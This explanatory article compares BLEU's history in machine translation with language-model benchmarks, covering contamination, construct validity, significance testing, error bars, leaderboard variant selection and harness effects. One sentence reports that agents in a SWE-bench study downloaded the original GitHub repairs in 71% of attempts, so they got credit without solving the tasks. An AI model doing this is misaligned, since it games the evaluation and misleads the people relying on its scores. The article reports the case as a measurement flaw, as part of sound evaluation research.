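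Contamination can raise scores without any gain in ability, so a benchmark that starts out hard can stop separating models early. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, which keep their questions secret to prevent contamination. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

BLEU had few problems of this kind, because a translation system could not memorize a WMT test set written after its developers had collected their training data. The closest parallel is probably the 2006 comparison of Systran with statistical systems, which had trained on text from the same source as the test sentences but had not seen the reference translations.

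### Why developers changed tests when translation researchers did not

BLEU probably stayed in use partly because even human translators scored far below 100, so researchers could always hope to gain another point. After a model scores 98% on FrontierMath, the next developer can improve on it by at most two points. If developers mainly want gains to report, as Reiter suspected of translation researchers, they will drop a test once it stops producing them.

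Changing tests is also easier than changing metrics was in translation, where authors often could not rescore older systems. Cognition could run several companies' models on its new benchmark and publish all the scores at once, without waiting for rivals to adopt the test.

Developers still don't switch benchmarks automatically. Four months after OpenAI's advice, Anthropic was reporting SWE-bench Verified, although it also reported SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Developers had avoided spending decades with a single measure, as happened with BLEU, but they hadn't found a sound measure to move to.

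### What lasts longer than the tests

Automatic grading has remained common even as the tests have changed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching, in which a program gives credit only if the model's answer matches a stored one, for at least some of their scoring. Human ratings appeared in 13.0% of the benchmarks, and only 1.8% relied on them alone.

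The use of exact matching is not clearly a case of lock-in. It requires few resources, and it may be the best method available for a math problem with one correct number. It is also less dominant than BLEU was. OpenAI has pointed to GDPval, a test on which trained reviewers grade professional work, as a model for future benchmarks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also has people rate the results on its test of interactive 3D design.

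The single headline number has lasted too. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the firm's tests of scientific work, 3D design and robotics. Someone choosing a model for one of those jobs would do better to ignore the overall rank.

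Even on a single test, one model can get very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organization's standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps, the score was 99.9%. OpenAI's announcement used the higher figure. BLEU scores also depended on the scoring program's settings, but they varied by only a couple of points, compared with about 37 here.

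Developers also still report the tests their rivals report. OpenAI featured AutomationBench in September, and Anthropic included it in November. This practice resembles the convention that kept BLEU in translation papers, and it keeps some results comparable. But the comparisons have many gaps. Vonk counted seven rows in Anthropic's table with no score for GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen notes that Fable ran at a much higher effort setting than Carbon on FrontierCode. On one cybersecurity test, the companies used different tasks.

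With so many tests available, a developer can also choose the ones that suit its model. One of Anthropic's two new models led on 13 of the 15 score lines in the company's own table. They may have been the best models at the time, but the seller's own table is weak evidence of that. Translation researchers had much less freedom to choose their tests while everyone expected them to report BLEU.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that companies use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. He proposes that every leaderboard publish audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset that exists.

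### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits like personality directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact matching. A high score is evidence of reasoning only if the problems require reasoning and the metric detects it.

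One check on a benchmark is whether its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, which is called *convergent validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should rise and fall together to some extent. The scores should also correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. If a math test's scores correlated as closely with history scores as with other math scores, the test might only be measuring how well models follow instructions or recall facts.

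Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced them to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected and assessed the final 445. They found that:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness
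- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 42.6% reused material from existing benchmarks
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- 53.4% presented any evidence for construct validity

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample covers research benchmarks published up to 2024, so it doesn't describe the commercial tests in the late-2026 announcements.

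Benchmarks that reuse old material can carry over its hidden limits. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's score on such problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

BLEU compares better with language-model benchmarks than its reputation suggests. Enough published studies had compared it with human ratings for Reiter to say where the metric worked and where it did not. Almost half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered no evidence of validity, and outside researchers have little time to supply that evidence when developers replace a test after a year or two.

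## How large must a BLEU difference be to mean anything?

No fixed number of BLEU points marks a real improvement, because a two-point difference can mean a lot between versions of one system and very little between unrelated systems. In both cases, the difference has to be larger than chance would produce, and both scores have to be calculated the same way. Many authors skipped these checks and relied on a rule of thumb that a gain of one or two points was enough.

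### Could the difference be chance?

A test set is a sample of the sentences a system might have to translate, and a different sample would give a different score. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured how much the score could change. He divided 30,000 sentences into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, and the BLEU score of one Spanish-to-English system ranged from 21 to 37 across the blocks. Neighboring sentences tend to share a topic and style, so he then drew each sample from across the whole collection. The scores still ranged from 27 to 31, a larger difference than most published gains, which are one or two points according to Mathur and colleagues.

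Textbook formulas can estimate this uncertainty for a metric that averages sentence scores, but BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set first. Koehn therefore used *bootstrap resampling*, which draws new test sets from the one at hand. Suppose system A scores higher than system B on 300 sentences. His *paired bootstrap* tests A's lead as follows:

1. Translate the 300 sentences once with each system.
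2. Draw 300 sentences at random from the same 300, putting each one back after drawing it. Some sentences will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Calculate both systems' BLEU scores on the new set and record which is higher.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. If A wins at least 95% of the time, call its lead statistically significant at the 95% level.

Because both systems translate the same sentences in step 3, an unusually hard set lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference between them. Koehn's Spanish-to-English system scored 28.9 on the full collection, and a Danish-to-English system scored 26.9 against the same English references. The Spanish system's score varied by about four points across the spread-out samples, but it scored lower than the Danish one in only one of the 100 samples, by 0.07 points.

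Koehn then counted how often the test correctly found the better system at the 95% level, treating the scores on all 30,000 sentences as the truth:

| Comparison | True difference | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese over Danish | 0.5 | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish over Portuguese | 1.5 | 33% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| Spanish over Danish | 2.0 | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
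| Danish over German | 4.3 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even 3,000 sentences were usually too few to detect a half-point difference, though this result rests on only ten test sets of that size. When the test did produce a conclusion, the stated confidence was slightly too low. Conclusions with 90% to 94.9% confidence were right 95% of the time.

Researchers still use the method. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) applies it to translation into Pnar, a language of northeastern India, with 371 test sentences. One change lowered the BLEU score by 1.02 points, with a *p-value* of 0.084. A p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The drop of about one point was therefore not significant on this test set. *Doc2FRC*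 (2026) resamples whole documents instead of single sentences, which makes sense because Koehn found that neighboring sentences resemble each other.

Significance testing was never universal, though. In the survey by Marie and colleagues, its use peaked in 2011, when 26 of 40 papers (65%) included it, and fell sharply after 2016.

Even a large BLEU difference can be statistically insignificant. Marie and colleagues showed this by replacing one sentence in a Japanese-to-English system's output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, as a malfunctioning system might produce. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not significant under the paired bootstrap. This test compares the two outputs on resampled test sets, about 37% of which leave out the altered sentence. The outputs are identical on those sets, so the original can win only about 63% of the time, however bad the altered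 sentence is.

### Chance in training

The paired bootstrap resamples the test sentences but keeps each system's translations fixed. Training involves random choices, so the same system trained again would translate somewhat differently.

Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured how much BLEU scores vary between tuning runs by tuning two Chinese-to-English systems 300 times each. The systems averaged 48.4 and 49.9 BLEU points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 across runs. When they compared a good run of the weaker system with a bad run of the stronger one, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). The opposite pairing gave p = 0.0003. A researcher who tuned each system only once could have got either result.

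Clark and colleagues recommended repeating the tuning at least three times. They also suspected that researchers trusted gains above one BLEU point partly from an unspoken sense that smaller gains often failed to replicate.

Neural systems have the same problem. The blog post *Statistical significance testing* (2020) compares two models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. By the paired bootstrap test, one was significantly better (p = 0.03). This was a single comparison, and one model may really have translated better. But if a researcher had also changed the model's design between the two runs, they would have credited the new design for the improvement.

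### Are the two scores comparable?

Before BLEU can count matching words, a program has to split the text into words, a step called *tokenization*. Suppose the reference is "the committee approved the long-term budget on Tuesday" and a system outputs the same sentence with "Monday" instead of "Tuesday". If the program treats "long-term" as one word, the output scores 84.1. If it splits "long-term" into two words, there are more matches and the score rises to 86.3, though the translation is the same.

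In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored a WMT 2017 system's translations in 12 language directions, using three common ways of preparing the text. The choice of method changed the score by about one point on average, and by as much as 1.8 points for German to English. WMT's own method gave the highest score for German to English but the lowest for English to Czech, so subtracting a fixed amount would not make the scores comparable.

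Other settings matter too:

- Ignoring capital letters raised the German-to-English score under WMT's method from 33.0 to 34.2.
- Adding a second reference raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25.
- A popular English-to-German test set from 2014 exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many authors didn't say which one they had used.

Post also tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used. He couldn't tell for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

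Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, which downloads the references itself, so that users can't alter them, and applies WMT's tokenization. It also prints a short line recording the settings, which authors can include in their papers. He modeled this on research into parsing, the automatic analysis of grammar, where a shared scoring program had kept results comparable for almost thirty years. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls SacreBLEU the "gold standard" for published scores.

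Researchers who use a standard program still need to check its settings. In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, the same Japanese translations score 2.1 with the default tokenization and 14.5 with the tokenization designed for Japanese.

Comparability matters most when researchers copy a rival's score from an earlier paper instead of calculating it themselves. Marie and colleagues found that this was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020 included copied scores. Some of those papers' authors had not used SacreBLEU.

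The 2.3-point range that Marie and colleagues found for one Japanese-to-English output shows the danger. They had processed the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system's translations and the references in several common ways:

| Processing | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None beyond SacreBLEU's own | 25.5 |
| All letters in lowercase | 26.9 |
| Tokenized in advance | 26.7 |
| Tokenized in advance, with standardized punctuation | 26.8 |
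| The same, with more aggressive splitting | 27.8 |

NiuTrans led by 1.1 BLEU points without extra processing. If its developers had copied the 27.8 from a paper, they would have thought they were 1.2 points behind. The same processing barely affected chrF, the character-based metric, which rose from 0.536 to 0.541 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers who copy scores also can't run a paired bootstrap, which needs the other system's translations. It is also harder for them to tell what caused an improvement, because the systems may have been trained on different data. Marie and colleagues found that 38.5% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared systems with different training data. In one of their own experiments, excluding training sentences longer than 60 word pieces, rather than the usual 120, lowered an English-to-German system's score from 30.9 to 26.6. Authors rarely mention this kind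 of filtering.

The problems often occurred together. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers, or 17.4%, relied on BLEU alone, compared their scores with copied ones without using SacreBLEU, ran no significance test and compared systems that used different data.

### Would people notice the difference?

If a comparison passes all these checks, the BLEU difference will probably appear again on similar sentences. Readers may still see no improvement, or may prefer the system with the lower score.

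Researchers traditionally answered this objection by citing BLEU's high correlation with human ratings. But a single outlier can inflate that correlation. When Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English-to-German systems from WMT 2019, BLEU's correlation was above 0.97 whenever the worst system was among the ten. Another metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 across all 22 systems but −0.01 without the two outliers, so it was useless for ranking the other 20.

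They identified outliers from the human scores alone. If $s$ is a system's score, then

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}}{\text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median of } |s - \text{median}|$$

and a system is an outlier if $z$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose five systems have human scores of 50, 70, 71, 72 and 74. The median is 71 and the typical distance from it is 1, so the MAD is 1.483. The worst system has a $z$ of −14.2 and the best has 2.0, so only the worst is an outlier. An ordinary standard deviation would have missed it. The score of 50 inflates the standard deviation so much that it ends up within two standard deviations of the mean.

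Even a correlation calculated without outliers doesn't show whether a particular gain is real. Mathur and colleagues therefore examined 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019. They applied the paired bootstrap to the BLEU scores and a separate significance test to the human ratings.

When two systems differed significantly by up to three BLEU points, human ratings showed no significant difference between them in more than half of the cases. For differences of three to five points, that share was still about a quarter. When the BLEU difference was not significant, people still preferred one of the systems about half the time. A conference that used BLEU to decide which papers to accept would need a very high threshold to keep out false gains, and would then reject many good ideas.

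These figures probably overstate how many of the gains were worthless. Human ratings are noisy, and most systems had only about 1,500 to 2,500 of them, so some of the smaller BLEU gains probably reflected real differences that failed to reach significance.

An earlier comparison also found that BLEU's reliability depended on the language direction. In *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014) collected new human ratings for systems from WMT 2012. Significance tests on BLEU scores agreed with tests on the human ratings for 53 of 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English systems, but for only 34 of 55 pairs of English-to-Spanish systems, too few to rule out chance.

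Two alternatives to the paired bootstrap gave the same number of correct conclusions. When Graham and colleagues required a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05, agreement on the Spanish-to-English pairs fell from 53 to 48, probably because some differences that people had noticed no longer counted as significant.

### How often people agree with a BLEU gain

In *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), Kocmi and colleagues calculated how often human raters agree with BLEU about which of two systems is better, for BLEU differences of various sizes. They used *pairwise accuracy*, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human raters do. This matches how researchers use metrics, which is to choose between two systems. It also avoids a problem they identify with correlations, that a metric's scale can differ between language pairs.

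They sorted their 6,530 pairs of systems by the difference in BLEU. For each size of difference, they took the 300 closest pairs and counted how often BLEU and the human raters preferred the same system. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\varphi_1}{1 + e^{-\varphi_2 x}}$$

Here $x$ is the score difference, $\varphi_1$ is the highest accuracy the metric can reach, and $\varphi_2$ sets how quickly it gets there. The curves give these thresholds, with chrF on a scale from 0 to 100:

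| Estimated accuracy | BLEU difference | chrF difference | COMET difference (2022 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 90% | never reached | 3.05 | 0.94 |

By this estimate, when two systems differ by one BLEU point, BLEU scores the worse system higher about a third of the time. Small gains on COMET, the learned metric, are much more informative. A COMET gain of 0.94 is more reliable than any BLEU gain in the table.

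The BLEU thresholds may be too low. Kocmi and colleagues chose the shape of their curve partly because it looked right. The curve reaches 80% accuracy at a difference of 2.34 BLEU points, but the data before smoothing reached it at about 3.5.

The thresholds also combine different kinds of comparison. A two-point gain was about 90% accurate between versions of one system and about 55% accurate between unrelated systems. The finding that BLEU never reaches 90% accuracy therefore applies to the pooled comparisons, and a developer improving a single system can expect higher accuracy. IBM's assumption that accidents of wording hurt all systems equally is also more plausible for two versions of one system, because they tend to phrase things alike.

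The thresholds may not apply to newer systems, because almost none of the systems in the data were based on large language models. Kocmi and colleagues also had too little data to tell whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU is as reliable as one from 60 to 61. They advised against rejecting a result just because its estimated accuracy is low.

### Why a significance test can't replace a threshold of size

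A significance test checks whether a difference is distinguishable from zero, and a large enough test set can make a tiny difference distinguishable. The arithmetic is easiest to see for a metric that averages sentence scores. If two systems differ by $d$ points on average, and the difference varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of $s$, then the test statistic for $n$ sentences is

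$$t = \frac{d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

A larger $t$ gives a smaller p-value. Take an invented case with a difference of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 10:

| Sentences | Difference | $t$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.10 |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 5.20 | 0.0000002 |

The systems are equally far apart in every row, so readers would be no more likely to notice the difference in the last one. When Kocmi and colleagues drew larger and larger test sets for three pairs of systems from WMT 2023, the score differences also stayed about the same while the p-values fell. Two different systems almost never have exactly the same quality, so an author with enough test sentences can nearly always report a significant difference.

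A minimum BLEU difference can't replace a significance test either. A two-point lead on 300 sentences may be luck, and the 6.8-point drop that Marie and colleagues produced came from a single sentence. An author needs to check both size and significance, and the significance test is easy to run because SacreBLEU has included the paired bootstrap since version 2.0.

A researcher can also build a minimum size into the test itself. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) does this for human ratings on a 100-point scale, with three points as the smallest difference of practical interest. Its *equivalence test* assumes that two conditions differ by at least three points, and the researcher can call the conditions practically equal only if the data provide evidence against that assumption. An ordinary test that finds no significant difference can't support that conclusion,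 because it may have had too little data to detect one.

An author who claims an improvement could test whether the gain is larger than some minimum, not just larger than zero. For BLEU, that minimum would have to be based on human ratings like those of Kocmi and colleagues, and it would have to be much higher for unrelated systems than for two versions of the same system.

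## Are small leads on language-model leaderboards real?

Many small leads on language-model leaderboards can't be distinguished from chance. On a benchmark with a few hundred questions, a lead of one or two percentage points is usually within the uncertainty of the scores, and differences in how developers run the test can shift scores by several more points. The statistics are simpler than for BLEU because most language-model benchmarks average a score over separate questions.

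### How precise is a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set, just as a translation test set is a sample of possible sentences. The *standard error* is the typical amount by which the score would vary from sample to sample. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

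If a model scores 80% on a 500-question test, the standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

If two models answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

For two models near 80%, that is 2.5 points, so one must lead by about 5 points before the difference is statistically significant.

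Usually both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends a paired test, like Koehn's for BLEU. It subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and uses the variance of those differences:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_A - s_B)}{n}}$$

When answers are either right or wrong, this variance is close to the share of questions that only one of the models gets right. If that share is 10%, or 50 of the 500 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and a lead of about 2.8 points is enough. One model would have to answer 32 of those 50 questions correctly, and the other model the remaining 18.

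| Questions | Lead needed, separate questions | Lead needed, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 points | 6.2 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

The table assumes scores near 80% and disagreement on 10% of the questions. A reader who knows only the two overall scores has to use the middle column, because the paired test needs the results for each question.

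If 2.8 points is the smallest lead a test can confirm, the test will miss a true 2.8-point difference about half the time, because the measured lead will often be smaller. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions under typical conditions to detect a true three-point difference 80% of the time, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

### Related questions and repeated runs

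These formulas assume that the questions are independent. MGSM, a math benchmark, has 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. The 2,500 questions therefore contain less information than their number suggests. Miller's *clustered* standard error corrects for this. It takes the difference between each question's score and the average score, and adds up these differences within each group before squaring them:

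$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

Here $D_c$ is the total for group $c$. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole groups, the differences add up instead of canceling out, and the standard error grows. If its results within each group were always identical, each group would count as a single question. For Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the simple formula had made the score look about three times as precise as it was.

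A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces the error this causes. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further answers help less and less, because they can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions.

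Repeated runs matter most for agents, which can go wrong at any of the many steps in a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in a model's output. Most papers report a single run, so a published gain of two or three points may be noise.

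### The best of ten tries

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all with a true score of 80%. It tests each on 500 questions and publishes the highest score. If the ten errors are independent, the published score will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, too high. The usual error bar of 1.8 points doesn't account for picking the best of ten scores, because it describes the error in a single test.

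In practice, the variants would probably all answer the same questions, so they would share part of their error. If each pair disagrees on 10% of the questions, the unshared part has a standard deviation of about one point, and picking the best variant adds about 1.5 points to the score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers were testing several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best result. Visitors to this website enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Publishing only the best result breaks this method's assumption that the results are an unbiased sample.

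The study drew on two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, Singh and colleagues also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

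Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals extended roughly 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the Arena's scale, a gap that size means voters would prefer the higher-scoring copy only about 52% of the time. But four places on the leaderboard also fit within that gap, so the ranks were much less certain than they looked. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance because it is about 2.2 standard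 errors, although the intervals overlap slightly.

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain by testing several variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but give it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

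LMArena is probably right that the effect fades, but it can be larger early on. With intervals as wide as those in the Cohere experiment, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 17 points on average. For a model whose developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena said it would label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays until someone reruns the test.

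Some variants really are better than others, so picking the best one isn't always luck. LMArena argues that helping developers find better variants is part of its job, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could use it. Singh and colleagues wanted all scores published and private variants limited, for example to three at a time. Without such rules, a developer whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger developer that submits only one model.

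Frequent testing also gives developers more user prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge. The result therefore doesn't show how much a developer would gain with the Arena's human voters.

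### One comparison in 23 languages

The number of questions a benchmark needs also depends on how different the models are. *Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from translation research to multilingual language models. It compares Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on the same 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, using GPT-4o to judge which answer is better, and repeats the comparison with five answers per prompt.

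Aya Expanse's lead, measured as its share of wins minus its share of losses, averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.93 in Hebrew to −0.21 in English, where Qwen did better. A few prompts were enough to establish a significant difference in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. With 300 prompts and no ties, a lead is significant only if it is larger than about 0.11, or 167 wins to 133 losses.

The test can't show which model is better in Chinese, but that doesn't mean the models are equally good. Inconclusive results like this are probably common, since most of the multilingual test sets that Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed had fewer than 500 prompts per language.

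Testing many languages also makes false positives more likely. If two models were equally good in all 23 languages and the tests were independent, there would still be a 69% chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction*, which WMT already uses, divides that level by the number of tests, so a p-value here would have to be below about 0.002. The Hebrew result would easily meet that threshold.

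### Test settings

Before SacreBLEU, two BLEU scores could differ because researchers had split the text into words differently. Language-model scores also depend on settings, including prompt wording, the number of attempts and computing resources. Scores for agents depend on the *harness* as well, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages the information it receives.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of one of these settings, the limit on computing resources. Its engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits with the same Claude model and harness. The score was six points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, the model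 could install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, and it solved tasks it had failed before. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads below three points unless the developers have documented and matched their settings.

The choice of harness can change a score by more than a small lead. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. But most such comparisons run each harness only once, so they can't separate the harness's effect from ordinary variation between runs. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of zero to eight points between harnesses running the same model, and only the largest was clearly different from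 zero.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the test without switching. No harness was best for every model. OpenCode trailed the other two by eight or nine points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. A leaderboard that uses the same harness for every model can therefore still favor some models over others.

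Internet access changed what the test measured even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the original repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han threw out those runs and blocked network access.

Even a change in the prompts can favor one model. Kreutzer and colleagues translated 250 prompts into another language and back, then repeated a comparison between Aya Expanse and Gemma 2. The average gap between the models' win rates changed by 0.02 to 0.14, depending on the translation program.

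These problems are harder to fix than BLEU's. Post could score the same translations again with different tokenization, but a new harness or memory limit changes what the model does, so someone has to pay to run it again. From a record of the settings, like the one SacreBLEU prints, readers could see which scores they shouldn't compare, but not what the scores would have been under equal conditions.

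### When small leads carry information

A small lead is better evidence if it appears on many benchmarks. Suppose one model leads another by 1.5 points on each of ten benchmarks with 500 questions, and the two disagree on 10% of the questions. Each lead is only about one standard error. But the average of ten independent results has a standard error of 0.45 points, so an average lead of 1.5 points is more than three standard errors. The direction of the leads is also evidence, because if two models were equally good, one of them would come out ahead on at least nine of ten tests only about 2% of the time.

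This works only if someone chooses the benchmarks before seeing the results. It also can't remove an advantage that affects every test, such as a better harness or a larger computing budget, which is why agreement across different settings is useful. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code kept the same order on AI research tasks in three harness settings, whether scored by the average of three attempts or by the best one.

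An overall index pools results in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 points on the firm's nine-test Intelligence Index. The firm gave Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 59. If each test had a standard error of three points and counted equally, the index would have a standard error of one point, and the difference between two models would have a standard error of 1.4. Fable's five-point lead over Carbon would then be significant, but Carbon's one-point lead over Opus would not.

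A single test is sometimes enough to show that a lead is real. On Artificial Analysis' test of 3D design, Fable 5.2 scored 1,271, with a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 1,204, with an interval from 1,176 to 1,232. The intervals don't overlap, so Fable's lead is probably not due to chance. Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus 5.5 is almost no evidence that Sonnet is better at 3D design.

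### How developers report uncertainty

Miller wrote in 2024 that companies usually printed the best score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead was significant. Some companies now report standard errors. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.1 gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap of 27.9 points, which is far larger than the errors.

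Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. If OpenAI's scores also had standard errors of about four points, a comparison of the two totals would show a significant difference only if the lead were about 11 points or more. A paired test might still find the nine-point gain significant, but it would require the results for each task.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks. Liu and Han point out that one model's scores on that benchmark varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, with most scores coming from single runs. The lead is therefore only slightly larger than a difference that can appear without changing the model.

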